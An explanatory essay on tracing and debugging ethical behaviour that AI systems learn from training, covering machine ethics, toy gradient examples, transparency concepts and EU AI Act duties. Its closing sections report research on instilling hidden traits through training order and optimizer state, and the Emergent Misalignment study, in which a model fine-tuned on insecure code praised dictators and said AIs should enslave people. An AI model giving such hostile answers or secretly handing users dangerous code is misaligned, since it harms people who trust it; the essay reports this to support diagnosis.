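# Tracing and debugging ethical behaviour that an AI system has learned

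## How an AI system comes to have ethical behaviour that nobody wrote down

Many AI systems now make choices that people would call ethical if a person made them. For example, a chatbot may advise someone on a family quarrel or refuse to help with a fraud. In most of these systems, the behaviour came from training on examples and on scores for the system's own attempts, and no programmer wrote a rule for it. Tracing such behaviour means working back from a choice to the part of the training that produced it. Debugging it means changing the training, or the trained system, to improve those choices.

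Developers need to trace an AI system's ethical behaviour when something goes wrong. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that caring for his elderly father has worn him out, and asks whether it would be so bad to stop giving his father the heart tablets he takes. The chatbot warmly answers that he has to put himself first. Its developers can see that the answer is harmful, but unless they know what the system learned it from, they can only guess how to fix it and cannot tell which other questions will produce the same fault.

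None of this requires a view on whether machines have morals, because the harmful answer about the tablets has a cause in training either way. *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) puts that question aside and describes the engineering task as getting artificial agents to act "as if they were moral agents".

### Written rules and learned cases

Machine ethics is the field that tries to build ethical decision-making into computers and robots. In *Artificial Morality*, Allen, Smit and Wallach (2005) divided its methods into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid approaches, and later writers have mostly kept this scheme.

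In a top-down system, people translate ethical knowledge they already have, such as a moral theory or a professional code, into something a machine can apply. *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments* (Sivill, 2019) gives the example of the "ethical governor" that Ronald Arkin and colleagues designed for military robots. Before the robot acts, the governor compares the proposed action with a predefined set of unethical outcomes and allows it only if it falls outside the set.

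When a system with hand-written ethical rules errs, its engineers can read the rules to look for the fault. A rule may be missing, or two rules may clash. Finding the fault can still be hard. Allen and colleagues point out that philosophers' principles often recommend incompatible actions, or none, and that engineers commonly cannot predict how a complex machine will act in a new situation, since hundreds of people may have built its parts. But somebody wrote each rule, so an engineer can find the line that states it.

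A bottom-up system learns its behaviour from experience. *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (2023) describes two forms of this experience, a dataset of labelled samples and trial and error. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) describe the working assumption that a machine can learn how to act if it receives enough correctly labelled data. They warn that it may learn the wrong rules, or fail on cases unlike those in its training data. "Rules" is used loosely here, because most learned systems behave as though they followed a rule but contain no sentence that states it. A few do produce explicit rules or cite past cases.

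### Two systems that learned from judged cases

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy, who holds that moral reasoning needs no general principles, suggested that artificial neural networks might show how anyone could learn right from wrong without them. (A neural network is a program made of many simple numerical units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections between them.) The philosopher Marcello Guarini followed this up with an early example, described in *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases* (Guarini, 2006). His small network sorted cases of killing and letting die into permissible and impermissible. According to *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)* (Wallach, 2007), Guarini trained it on 22 cases, such as one in which Jack kills Jill and innocent lives are saved, and it then sorted 38 new cases fairly well.

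Guarini has described in detail a later, larger version, which had 59 training cases and 267 test cases. The network takes in a case one phrase at a time: who acts, whether that person kills or allows to die, who dies, and then any motives and consequences. Each phrase enters as a string of eight numbers, 24 internal units build up a representation of the whole case, and the network outputs a single number. Training pushes that number towards 1 for permissible cases and −1 for impermissible ones. For example, killing in self-defence to protect the innocent is labelled 1, and killing to make money is labelled −1. The procedure contains no moral rule.

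Wallach reports that the early version of the network could neither deduce a principle nor offer a rationale for its classifications. Guarini (2013), in *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences*, grants that the later version, on its own, cannot represent reasons explicitly or offer them to anybody. Wallach also says the early version might show a bias for or against one sex that nobody meant to teach it, unless the training cases had Jack and Jill performing exactly the same acts. Checking the 22 labels would not have revealed this bias, because every label could be right.

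Delphi worked on a far larger scale. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021; journal version 2025) describes how Delphi's developers compiled the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgements on everyday situations, from four existing datasets. They used Social Chemistry for social norms, part of the ETHICS benchmark for further moral judgements, Moral Stories for judgements set in short narratives, and the Social Bias Inference Corpus for prejudice such as racism and sexism. The judgements came from crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, and the developers kept them unchanged.

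Delphi takes a situation or question in ordinary English and returns a short verdict, such as that an action is rude or fine. The verdict doesn't identify the training examples that led to it. If Delphi returns a negative verdict on something harmless, the cause may be one crowdworker's odd label, or a phrase that happened to appear with blame in one of the datasets. The two causes would need different repairs, but a developer who has only the verdict cannot tell them apart.

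### Parameters, loss and the gradient step

Training itself is simple arithmetic, repeated a great many times. A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers inside it that training adjusts. Write all of them together as θ. For a training example z (one document, one conversation, one judged case), the loss L(z, θ) is a single number that measures how far the model's output is from the output the example calls for. A bad miss gives a large loss and a good match gives a loss near zero. The gradient ∇L(z, θ) then lists, for every parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly. One step of training moves all the parameters a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

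θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(z, θ_old)

In words: new parameters equal old parameters minus step size times gradient. The step size η is a small number that the developers choose.

A toy model, much simpler than Guarini's network but with similar cases, shows what a step does. Each phrase has one parameter, its weight, which starts at 0. For each case, the model adds up the weights of the phrases in it to get a score s, then converts s into a probability that the act is permissible, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). At the start, p is therefore 0.5 for every case. The loss is −ln p when the label is "permissible" and −ln(1 − p) when it is "impermissible". The gradient for each phrase in the case is p − 1 if the label is "permissible" and p if it is "impermissible", and the gradient for every other phrase is zero. The step size is 0.1, and the example leaves out the victim for brevity.

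In the first training example, Jill kills in self-defence, and the label is "permissible". The gradient is −0.5 for each of the three phrases, so each weight rises by 0.05. In the second, Jack kills to make money, and the label is "impermissible". Its score is already 0.05, because "kills" gained that much from the first example. So p is 0.512, and the weights of its three phrases each fall by 0.051.

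| Phrase | Weight at the start | After the first example | After the second example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jill (as the one who acts) | 0 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Jack (as the one who acts) | 0 | 0 | −0.051 |
| kills | 0 | 0.050 | −0.001 |
| in self-defence | 0 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| to make money | 0 | 0 | −0.051 |

Most people would accept both labels. But when the model is now given a killing with no stated motive, p is 51.2 per cent if Jill does it and 48.7 per cent if Jack does. The gap is tiny after two steps, but it would grow if training kept repeating the same two cases. Wallach describes this kind of bias. It arises in the toy model because a gradient step changes every parameter that affects the output, so the name gained as much weight as the self-defence did. REINS's *Can we build artificial moral agents using machine learning?*, a short critical blog post from a research project, objects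 to learned morality partly for this reason. It argues that learning systems handle statistical relations well and causal ones badly, and that they will copy and probably magnify the biases of whoever supplies the training set. The post offers no experiment, but the toy model supports the first of these claims.

In tracing, an association is a learned link between a situation, a concept and a response. Here the situation is a killing, the concept is self-defence and the response is the verdict "permissible". The unwanted link from Jill to leniency is also an association.

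A network can also learn an association that does not decide its verdict. Guarini gave his later network a case in which Jill kills Jack to free herself from an imposed burden, and so escapes nine months in bed and an invasion of her privacy. The network classified the act as impermissible, as it had been trained to. But the pattern of activity across its 24 internal units was closer, on a statistical measure of distance, to the patterns for permissible cases. Guarini attributes this to the many training cases with those motives and results that were labelled "permissible", and thinks the killing outweighed them in the final output. If he is right, the network had learned to associate those motives and results with "permissible", but its verdict did not show this.

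In the toy model, anyone can read an association off the table because each weight belongs to one phrase. A real network can't be read this way, because a concept such as self-defence typically depends on many parameters, each of which also affects much else.

### Where ethical behaviour enters a language model

Today's language models have billions of parameters or more, and developers adjust them with the same basic step. They usually average the gradient over a batch of examples, and they refine the formula to take earlier gradients into account. Training generally has three stages, which differ in where the examples come from and what counts as a good output.

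In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict a very large body of text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. The loss for each prediction is −ln of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The model can learn about ethics this way without anyone intending it, because the text includes advice columns, court judgments, novels and online quarrels. To predict how people finish a sentence like "Leaving her there alone was", it has to learn what people blame each other for. *The Moral Choice Machine* (Jentzsch, Schramowski and colleagues, 2019) argued that a program can derive human-like moral choices automatically from ordinary collections of text. The text also includes people urging cruelty or excusing neglect, and the loss rewards good predictions of those passages just as much.

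Next, in fine-tuning, the developers continue training the model on a much smaller set of chosen examples, often conversations with the kind of reply they want. They can keep the same loss function. Developers use this stage to teach ethical behaviour on purpose, for example by including polite refusals of dangerous requests, but the examples can also teach behaviour that nobody intended. Replies written to show sympathy may teach the model to agree with whatever the user proposes. A narrow set of bad examples can also lead to broadly harmful behaviour, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

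In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts rather than copying a given reply, and something scores them: a person, a second model that has learned to predict which replies people prefer, or an automatic check. In a simple version, the loss for an attempt is −(score − average score) × ln(probability of the attempt). A gradient step makes attempts that scored above average more likely and those that scored below average less likely. The model learns whatever ethical behaviour earns a high score, but the score is only a number and doesn't record what earned it. If raters tend to prefer warm replies to blunt ones, training will favour warmth, and may do so even where only the blunt reply would have protected somebody.

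Developers do write some principles down. Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models, and OpenAI publishes a Model Spec. These documents make current practice something of a hybrid in the old terminology. Unlike the list inside Arkin's governor, however, they affect a model mostly through training, in which people or other models use the principles to write examples and score replies. The model's behaviour depends on those examples and scores, and on everything it retains from pretraining, and it can depart from the written text without anyone having decided that it should.

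The advice about the heart tablets could have come from any of the stages. Pretraining might have supplied it from forum threads in which exhausted carers tell each other to put themselves first. Fine-tuning might have taught the model to side with the user, or reinforcement learning might have favoured replies that comforted people. The stages can also combine. For example, pretraining may supply the sentiment and a later stage may make the model more likely to express it. The cause may also lie outside training, because instructions that a company places before the conversation can change an answer without changing the model's parameters. The developers can check those instructions in a minute, so they may want to check them first. If the model gives the same advice without them, the cause lies somewhere in training, but the man's conversation with the chatbot would look the same whichever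 stage was responsible.

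## Seeing how a decision was reached and knowing where it came from

Suppose the chatbot's developers could see every calculation that led to its advice about the heart tablets. They might find that the man's tiredness pushed the answer strongly towards comfort, and that the word "tablets" hardly affected it. They would then understand the answer much better, but they still wouldn't know whether old forum threads or the raters' preference for warm replies had made the model respond to tiredness that way, or what to change to stop it.

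When people ask why a system did something, they may be asking any of four questions:

1. Which parts of the input mattered to the answer?
2. What computation turned the input into the answer?
3. What in training produced the disposition behind the answer, meaning the model's tendency to behave this way across many situations?
4. What change to training would correct it?

Decision transparency means being able to answer the first two questions about a finished system. Retraceability means being able to answer the last two, by tracing a behaviour back to the examples, rewards and training stages that produced it.

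Answering one of these questions can leave the others open. If the developers delete the man's remark about being worn out and the advice changes, they know that the remark mattered but not how the model used it. They can also correct a fault without finding its source, for example by training the model on a few hundred good answers about medicines. That may be enough, but whatever caused the old behaviour is still in the training data and may still affect what the model tells somebody who is tired of pushing a relative's wheelchair.

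### Two toy judges

Two imaginary judges show that a system can have either property without the other. The first, the formula judge, scores every act like this:

score = −2 × harm + 1 × consent

Harm is 0 (none), 1 (moderate) or 2 (severe), and consent is 1 if the person affected agreed and 0 otherwise. A positive score means "permissible", a negative one means "impermissible", and zero means no verdict. If a surgeon performs a painful operation on a patient who agreed to it, harm and consent are both 1, so the score is −1 and the verdict is "impermissible". Most people would call that a mistake, and anybody can see that it happened because harm subtracted two points and consent added only one.

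The formula doesn't show where the −2 and the 1 came from. Suppose human raters gave each training case a number, and training then chose the two weights that minimised the sum of the squared differences between the scores and the ratings. All three training sets below produce the same formula. The last column shows what happens if the developers try an obvious repair by adding one new case (the operation, with a rating of 1) and training again.

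| Training set | Cases and ratings | Weights for harm and consent | Score for the operation after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Moderate harm without consent: −2. Consent without harm: 1. | −2 and 1 | 0.33 |
| B | Moderate harm with consent: −1. Severe harm with consent: −3. | −2 and 1 | 0 |
| C | Moderate harm without consent: −3 from one rater, −1 from another. Consent without harm: 1. | −2 and 1 | 0.20 |

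The repair works for sets A and C but fails for set B. The raters of set A never considered a harmful act that somebody had agreed to, so the formula scored it by adding two ratings of other things. Adding one new case corrects the score. In set B, a rater had already given this kind of act −1, so the new rating and the old one cancel out. Set B's developers need to change the old rating, and if they replace it with 1, the operation scores 1. Set C contains a hidden disagreement between two raters about how bad harm is, which its developers might well want to know about even though the repair works.

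Studying the formula more closely would not help them choose, because infinitely many training sets give the same two weights. With this way of fitting, the weights depend only on five totals from the training set: the sums of harm², consent², harm × consent, harm × rating and consent × rating.

The second judge, the copying judge, stores a thousand judged cases. When a new case arrives, it finds the most similar stored case and copies the verdict. Asked about the heart tablets, it answers "permissible" and cites case 212, in which an exhausted woman stops cooking for her father. The developers now know which stored verdict the answer came from. They can also work out what deleting case 212 would do, because the judge would copy the next most similar case instead.

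But if a neural network measures similarity by turning each case into several hundred numbers and comparing them, the developers may have no idea why missing a meal counted as similar to missing heart medicine. The copying judge's decisions can be traced only up to a point, because knowing that a verdict came from case 212 doesn't show which of the network's own training examples taught it to treat a meal like a medicine. Deleting case 212 may also achieve nothing, since its verdict is reasonable and the next most similar case could easily be another tired carer who skips a chore.

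An ordinary language model is harder to trace than either judge, because nobody can work out its behaviour by reading its parameters and it cites no stored case. Researchers study how a model reached a decision by looking inside it for features, which are patterns of activity that roughly match a concept. They study where a behaviour came from with influence functions, which estimate how the behaviour would change without a given training example.

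### Opaque to whom, and about what

Philosophers discussed a similar problem in computer simulation before they discussed it in AI. Paul Humphreys, in *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods* (2009), calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know everything about the process that bears on what it can show. It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible for them to know all of that. The definition applies to a process and a person, and a learned system involves at least two processes. The formula judge's scoring is open to everyone, but the training that produced it is opaque to anyone who no longer has the table of ratings.

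A system can be opaque even when every part of it is open to inspection. *The Ethics of Deep Learning AI and the Epistemic Opacity Dilemma*, a 2020 post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, contrasts opacity with inaccessibility, using the example of a celestial object too far away for any telescope to detect. Engineers can stop a neural network, copy its memory and step through its code line by line, and they may still not understand what it has learned. Similarly, a company can own every document its model was trained on and have no idea which ones mattered. People outside the company usually can't see the documents at all.

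The post quotes Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on cause and effect, who complains that when deep learning fails "you don't have a clue about what went wrong and what should be fixed". Pearl adds that you cannot tell whether the fault is in the program, the method or a change in the environment. He presents this as a loss of transparency, but he mostly wants to know where the fault came from and how to fix it, and a perfect view of the finished network would tell him only part of this. As a remedy, the post proposes building ethical goals into the training loss. This may be a good idea, though the post concedes that nobody would know why such a system worked. It would also give developers more learned ethical behaviour to trace.

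Kathleen Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020) divides transparency into three kinds. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm the system as a whole follows. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm, and run transparency is knowledge of what happened when the program ran on a particular occasion, with the actual data and machine used. People normally apply these ideas to the finished system, but training is also a program run, so one can ask for run transparency about it too, including which examples the model received, in what order, and whether the hardware failed halfway through. A complete record of training would help greatly in retracing a behaviour, but it would not be enough, because it would list everything that happened without identifying what made the model side with tired carers.

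In *Outlining Traceability* (2021), Joshua Kroll takes traceability to mean establishing how a system worked, how people made it and for what purpose, so that the record explains why it behaves as it does. Retraceability, as defined here, is narrower because it concerns the causal path from examples and rewards to a behaviour. The broader version matters in practice. If the raters preferred warm replies because a manager had instructed them to, the developers should probably change the instructions, but they would not learn this from the training examples alone.

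Interpretability researchers try to work out what goes on inside trained models. In the essay *Interpretability Creationism* (2023), Naomi Saphra criticises her own field for neglecting how models develop, and compares much of its work to explaining animals without evolution. Researchers find a structure in a finished model and propose a use for it, when it may be a leftover from an earlier phase of training. Suppose the chatbot's developers find a pattern of activity that appears whenever a user sounds tired. They might conclude that the model developed it to comfort people. If they had saved copies of the model at intervals during training, they might discover that the pattern formed early in pretraining, when it helped to predict the next word in novels, and became linked to comforting replies much later. That would narrow the search to a stage of training, though not to particular examples.

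### Decision trees, precedent and Santos-Lang's defence of learning machines

One response to opaque systems is to build transparent ones instead. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), imagine a bank that uses machine learning to recommend which mortgage applications to approve. A rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination. The bank replies that this is impossible because the algorithm never receives the applicant's race. Yet the approval rate for black applicants has been falling steadily. In a test with ten genuine applicants whom a separate panel considers equally qualified, the algorithm accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones.

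Bostrom and Yudkowsky write that it may be "nearly impossible to understand why, or even how" this happens if the bank used a complicated neural network or a genetic algorithm, which develops programs by repeatedly keeping and varying the most successful ones. A decision tree would be much easier to inspect. It is a series of questions about the applicant, chosen during training, in which each answer leads to another question or to a verdict. An auditor reading the tree might discover that it uses the addresses of people who were born in, or used to live in, mostly poor areas.

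The auditor would then know how the tree reached its decision, but not why it learned to decide that way, because the same tree could result from different histories. Perhaps the bank's staff used to turn down people from those areas out of prejudice, and the tree learned from their decisions. Or perhaps it learned from records of who repaid, and people from those areas had in fact missed more payments, possibly because the bank had charged them more. The first history calls for different labels, while the second raises the question of whether the bank should use repayment records in this way at all.

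A decision tree has an advantage here that Bostrom and Yudkowsky don't mention. Every training example ends up at exactly one of the tree's verdicts, so a bank that has kept its data can list the past loans behind any refusal. This only partly retraces the decision, because training also used many other loans to choose the questions higher up the tree.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky's chapter recommends decision trees and Bayesian networks (which link variables by explicit probabilities) because programmers can inspect them. It argues separately that AI algorithms in general should be predictable to the people they govern when they take over social functions, as legal precedent is. Courts follow earlier decisions, which may look strange to an engineer who expects technology to keep improving, but it lets people write contracts knowing how judges will enforce them. Writers on machine ethics sometimes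 merge the two arguments, describing the chapter as a case for decision trees on grounds of both transparency and predictability, with precedent as the model. But a system can have one of these properties without the other. The copying judge follows precedent quite literally, yet nobody could predict its verdicts without knowing which cases it would treat as alike.

Chris Santos-Lang has defended neural networks and genetic algorithms against this sort of preference. He first made his case in 2002, well before Bostrom and Yudkowsky's chapter appeared, so although it opposes their position, it is not a reply to the chapter. He argues that the norms of any age must be free to change, including today's norms of transparency and predictability, and that people have been less vulnerable than machines to criminal hackers because they fail to live up to such norms. When he republished the paper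 as *Ethics for Artificial Intelligences* (2011), he added that people have no more reason to be pessimistic about how learning machines will turn out morally than about how their own children will.

The argument about hackers is partly right. A fraudster who obtains the bank's decision tree knows what to put on the form, and the same answers will work at every branch that uses the tree. But Bostrom and Yudkowsky also want protection from manipulation, and their example is a shape that stops a luggage scanner from recognising the pistol beside it. Neural networks are vulnerable to this kind of attack, as researchers have repeatedly found small changes to a picture that make a network misread it. Being hard for people to understand is therefore poor protection.

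Santos-Lang's later work relies more on variety. *Moral ecology approaches to machine ethics* (2015) observes that a nurse can specialise in personal care because others in the hospital look after standard procedures and profitability. It suggests that designers might build diverse teams of machines that resemble the best human teams, instead of mass-producing one ideal machine. *Our Responsibility to Manage Evaluative Diversity* adds a procedure, which is to measure how differently the members of a human team evaluate things, add machines that differ in similar ways, and monitor the balance. On his website, Santos-Lang writes that readers at first misunderstood the positive part of an early paper, apparently the one from 2002.

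A diverse team would make tracing harder in one respect, because an investigator would first have to find out which machine's evaluation prevailed. But if one machine approved of stopping the tablets and the others did not, the developers could compare their training and look for the difference. More importantly, if Santos-Lang is right that ethical standards have to keep changing, somebody has to keep correcting the machines. An engineer can sometimes correct a decision tree by rewriting a question, but correcting a neural network usually means changing its training, which requires some idea of what the training does. So his case for learning machines is also a reason to want retraceable ones, even if one cares little about seeing how each decision was reached.

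### Whether people meet the same standard

The comparison with children suggests an objection to the whole project. Nobody asks a kind person to prove where their kindness came from, so a machine should not have to either. *Towards Provably Moral AI Agents in Bottom-Up Learning Frameworks* (Shaw, Stöckel et al., 2018) takes this line, arguing that a machine should not have to meet any standard that people may fail to meet themselves. It concludes that designers need not justify how a machine learned its morals, and that an evaluation should look only at the machine's behaviour and moral rules. The paper does not claim that people are unable to trace their moral habits, but that claim is plausible and strengthens its argument. Someone who would never read another person's letters, for example, can seldom name the events that taught them not to.

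What Shaw and colleagues offer instead is a set of checks on the result. One comes from learning theory, which gives a number of training cases m that is enough to guarantee a low error rate:

m ≥ (1/ε) × (ln|H| − ln δ)

Here ε is the highest error rate that the designers will accept, δ is the risk they will accept of exceeding it, and |H| is the number of different models that training could produce. For a model with d parameters, each of which can take k values, |H| is k^d. If ε is 1 per cent, δ is 5 per cent and each of the formula judge's two weights can take 100 values, then |H| is 10,000 and about 1,220 cases are enough. A model with a billion such parameters would need roughly 460 billion cases.

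Shaw and colleagues note that far fewer cases may be enough in practice, but the guarantee would then no longer hold. They also admit that collecting enough cases may be harder than writing the moral rules by hand. The guarantee also assumes that the designers draw the training cases evenly from all the situations the machine might meet, and that a correct model is among those the machine could learn.

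Even when all this holds, an error rate is an average over all questions. If fewer than one question in a hundred comes from an exhausted carer, a chatbot could answer all of those questions with dangerous advice and still be within the limit.

Two further checks have a similar gap. Shaw and colleagues suggest letting a group of learning agents copy one another's choices, more closely where they trust each other, until they settle on common principles. They also suggest extracting logical statements from the network, so that the system can raise an alarm when two statements conflict. But if all the agents had learned to tell tired people to put themselves first, they would agree with each other, and the principle that a tired carer may stop contains no contradiction. The fault would pass both checks and go unnoticed unless somebody happened to test for it.

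Pearl also gives a reason to doubt that people and machines are in the same position. In passages quoted by the Blog of the APA, he says we can forgive our meagre understanding of human brains because other people's brains work the same way as ours, which lets us talk to people, learn from them and instruct them. If a carer's friend gives bad advice about heart tablets, someone can explain what the tablets do, and the friend will probably apply the lesson to insulin without further help. Developers have less reason to expect this of a model whose training they do not understand.

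The friend advises only a few people, while a chatbot with one set of parameters may answer millions, so a single bad association can harm many people in the same way. Developers also have powers over a model that no parent has over a child. They chose the training material, can keep it, and with enough money can remove part of it and retrain the model.

People also hold each other to stricter standards than the objection implies. Good conduct is enough in a friend, but if several pilots from one flying school make the same mistake, investigators look at what the school taught them. They do this to prevent another accident, so it would be irrelevant to object that the pilots need not justify how they learned to fly.

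The objection does succeed against the stronger demand that nobody use a machine until its makers can trace every one of its moral habits. By that standard, no person could practise medicine and no current language model could be used. But for the chatbot's developers, retraceability is mainly a way to find the fault and guess where else it will appear. The objection mistakenly treats it as something a machine must show to earn trust.

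### What EU law requires and what an investigator would need

The European Union's AI Act contains three limited duties that bear on these questions. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically while they operate. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that seriously affect them, if the decision relied on a high-risk system of a kind the Act lists. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content they used for training.

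The bank in Bostrom and Yudkowsky's example is a good test, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes judging whether people are creditworthy. (Family advice from a general chatbot is not on the list, so the man with the sick father could probably not rely on Article 12 or Article 86.)

| Duty | What it could tell an investigator about the mortgages | What the investigator would still lack |
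|---|---|---|
| Logs (Article 12) | When the system ran, and events that point to a risk or help others to monitor it | The reason why the model treats certain addresses as a bad sign |
| Explanation (Article 86) | The role that the system played in the decision, and the decision's main elements | The past loans or ratings behind that treatment, and what would correct it |
| Training summary (Article 53) | The main sources of data for a general-purpose model, if the bank's system uses one | The individual examples, their effects, and the data that the bank added itself |

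Logs and explanations thus provide decision transparency at most, and may not provide even that. In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, Piernot and Ana Jankov describe how an AI-assisted decision usually emerges from a chain of models, data sources, software and human interventions that several organisations control. Companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but often not the model version, the prompt, the retrieved documents, the thresholds or any later processing. The supplier may also update or replace the model, so a system that passed its tests in spring may behave differently by autumn. As a result, Piernot and Jankov write, the organisation that has to explain a decision often does not have the evidence.

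The Act generally requires companies to keep these logs for at least six months, but a steady fall in mortgage approvals for one group of applicants may take longer than that to notice.

Of the three duties, only the published summary directly concerns training, and it is mainly meant to help copyright holders and others see what kinds of material a company used. It describes that material by collection and website. If the summary for the chatbot in the earlier example named a forum for carers, the developers would learn nothing new, and outsiders would have reason to suspect that the forum had affected the advice but no evidence that it had.

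Most of these rules are not yet in full effect. The duty to publish a summary has applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and models already on the market then have until 2 August 2027. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. According to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (*The National Law Review*, July 2026), the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to the listed uses, such as credit scoring, and the later one to AI inside products that already have their own safety laws. It is less clear whether anyone can use Article 86 before December 2027, because it is in a different chapter of the Act but depends on the same definition of a high-risk system.

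To trace the refusals to their source, an investigator would need material that these duties do not provide: the loans and labels the model learned from, the instructions given to anyone who rated them, copies of the model saved at different points in training, and a record of later changes. Article 74 lets market surveillance authorities see the training data of a high-risk system where their task requires it. With that data, the investigator could form a theory, for example that the refusals go back to one branch's decisions in the 1990s. To test it, somebody would have to retrain the model without those decisions and see whether the refusals stopped.

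## Why training keeps no record of which example taught what

The investigator would have to retrain the bank's model because its parameters don't record which loans shaped them. Rillo (2026), in *What loss.backward() actually does*, explains training with a small engine written in C. In that engine, the line of code that updates each parameter overwrites the old value with the new one and contains no reference to the example behind the gradient.

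### How one training step buries another

Developers could in principle keep the old parameter values. A model with 8 billion parameters, at two bytes each, fills 16 gigabytes, so a copy after each of a million steps would fill 16 petabytes. Even this archive would show only the overall effect of each step, because each step averages over a batch of examples. A very slight rise in a parameter could mean that every example in the batch pushed it up a little, or that half of them pushed it up hard and the other half pushed it down almost as hard.

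Training also doesn't store each example in a separate part of the model. A conversation about a tired carer slightly changes an enormous number of parameters, and the next document, perhaps a recipe, changes many of the same ones.

In the toy model of killings, the example of Jill's self-defence raised the weight for "kills" by 0.050, and the example of Jack's killing for money then lowered it by 0.051. Anybody who saw only the final −0.001 would think that training had hardly changed the weight.

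If the two examples swap places but keep their labels, "kills" ends at +0.001 instead. A killing with no other details then comes out very slightly permissible, rather than very slightly impermissible as in the original order. In a model this simple, the order would matter less as training repeated the two cases. But a language model may be trained on much of its pretraining text only once, and very different sets of parameters can fit the data about equally well, so the order can leave a lasting difference.

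Random starting values can matter even more. Suppose that the phrases "in secret" and "from a parent" always appear together in the training cases. Each step then changes both weights by the same amount, so the gap between them never changes. If training lowers each weight by 0.2 and both began at 0, both end at −0.2. If "in secret" began at 0.3 and "from a parent" at −0.3, they end at 0.1 and −0.5. The two models agree on every training case, because the weights add up to −0.4 either way. But when something happens in secret and no parent is involved, the first model disapproves and the second approves. The second model's approval came from a random starting value and the lack of any case that would have corrected it, not from any training example.

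Something similar happens in real language models. Long and Paulo (2026, *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*) trained models to continue lists of random numbers, and excluded certain numbers from the loss so that the model did not learn to predict them. Choosing the right numbers to exclude changed which animal the model named as its favourite. The numbers that worked best differed between models, and between runs of the same training recipe with a different random seed or data order. They call the paper a preliminary note and are unsure why the method works. If the result holds up, whether an example pushes a model towards a particular animal depends on the training run as well as on the example.

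Each training step usually draws on a stored running average of earlier gradients, so its update also partly reflects the steps before it. *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training* (2026) argues that this average can hold the signal for a trait (here, a preference for owls) and that later training decides what effect the signal has. As a control, the researchers randomly flipped the signs of gradients during the same stretch of training, and the later effects looked broadly similar. The comparison rests on single aggregate figures with no measure of uncertainty, but it suggests that later training can carry forward the effects of random changes in much the same way as those of a learned signal.

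### Six judged cases about a lie

Even a perfect record of training would not settle what it means for an example to cause a behaviour. A system might learn from six judged cases, all about someone who tells a sick friend a comforting lie. The lie is judged wrong in cases 1 to 4 and acceptable in cases 5 and 6. The system follows the majority and gives no verdict if there is a tie.

| Cases removed | Cases left that say "wrong" | Cases left that say "acceptable" | Verdict |
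|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 | Wrong |
| Any one of cases 1 to 4 | 3 | 2 | Wrong |
| Case 5 or case 6 | 4 | 1 | Wrong |
| Any two of cases 1 to 4 | 2 | 2 | None |
| Any three of cases 1 to 4 | 1 | 2 | Acceptable |

Several cases caused the verdict together, and no single one can be called the cause. Removing three of the first four cases reverses the verdict, but removing any one of the six leaves it unchanged. The obvious test, which is to check for each case whether the verdict would have been different without it, therefore finds no cause.

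Duplicates make tracing harder. If a training set contains the same advice column ten times, any one copy might have been enough to teach the association, in which case deleting the other nine would not remove it.

One could measure the lead instead of the verdict. "Wrong" leads by two with all six cases, by one without case 1, and by three without case 5. The lead is more useful to measure because removing any one case changes it, even though the verdict stays the same. But a developer who wants to reverse the verdict still has to find a group of cases whose removal would reverse it. Six cases give only 64 possible groups to try, counting the empty one, while a million training examples give about 170 quadrillion groups of three.

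The six-case system is also easier to investigate than a neural network would be, because every case has exactly one vote. In a network, the effect of one example depends on which others are present. Case 1 might have a large effect if it is the only example about a dying friend, but almost none if there is another.

### When the examples are out of reach

At a minimum, the investigator needs the six cases, and often won't have them. Some methods find wrongly labelled examples by tracking how a model's handling of each one changes during training. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) points out that these methods need records of the whole training run, which do not come with a model that somebody else hands over. The paper's own method does not need those records. It uses the finished model to compare the gradients for one example under two different labels, so the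 investigator must still have the example.

Sometimes even the developers never see the training data. In federated learning, for example, several hospitals might train a shared model by exchanging only parameter updates, while each keeps its own patients' files. This protects patients' privacy, but if the model learns to give old people worse advice, no single hospital can search all the files for the cause.

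### Behaviour that does not resemble the examples

If the chatbot's developers do have all their data, they would probably begin by searching it for mentions of tablets, carers and elderly fathers. This makes sense if the model learned to give bad advice from examples of bad advice, but it may have learned to do so from something else.

The best-known demonstration is *Emergent Misalignment*, published by Jan Betley and colleagues in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. Then they asked it open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20 per cent of its answers were harmful or hostile on eight questions selected for the main test, and about 6 per cent were on a wider set. The original model gave almost no such answers. The fine-tuned model praised dictators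 and said that AIs should enslave people, though its new training examples contained only code.

In a control, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it to teach a class on computer security. The harmful answers almost disappeared. The code was the same in both versions, so the code alone can't have caused them. The model apparently gave harmful answers because its training examples showed an assistant secretly giving dangerous code to a user who trusted it. One explanation is that training strengthened a general tendency to act like a malicious character. Researchers have since looked for this tendency inside models.

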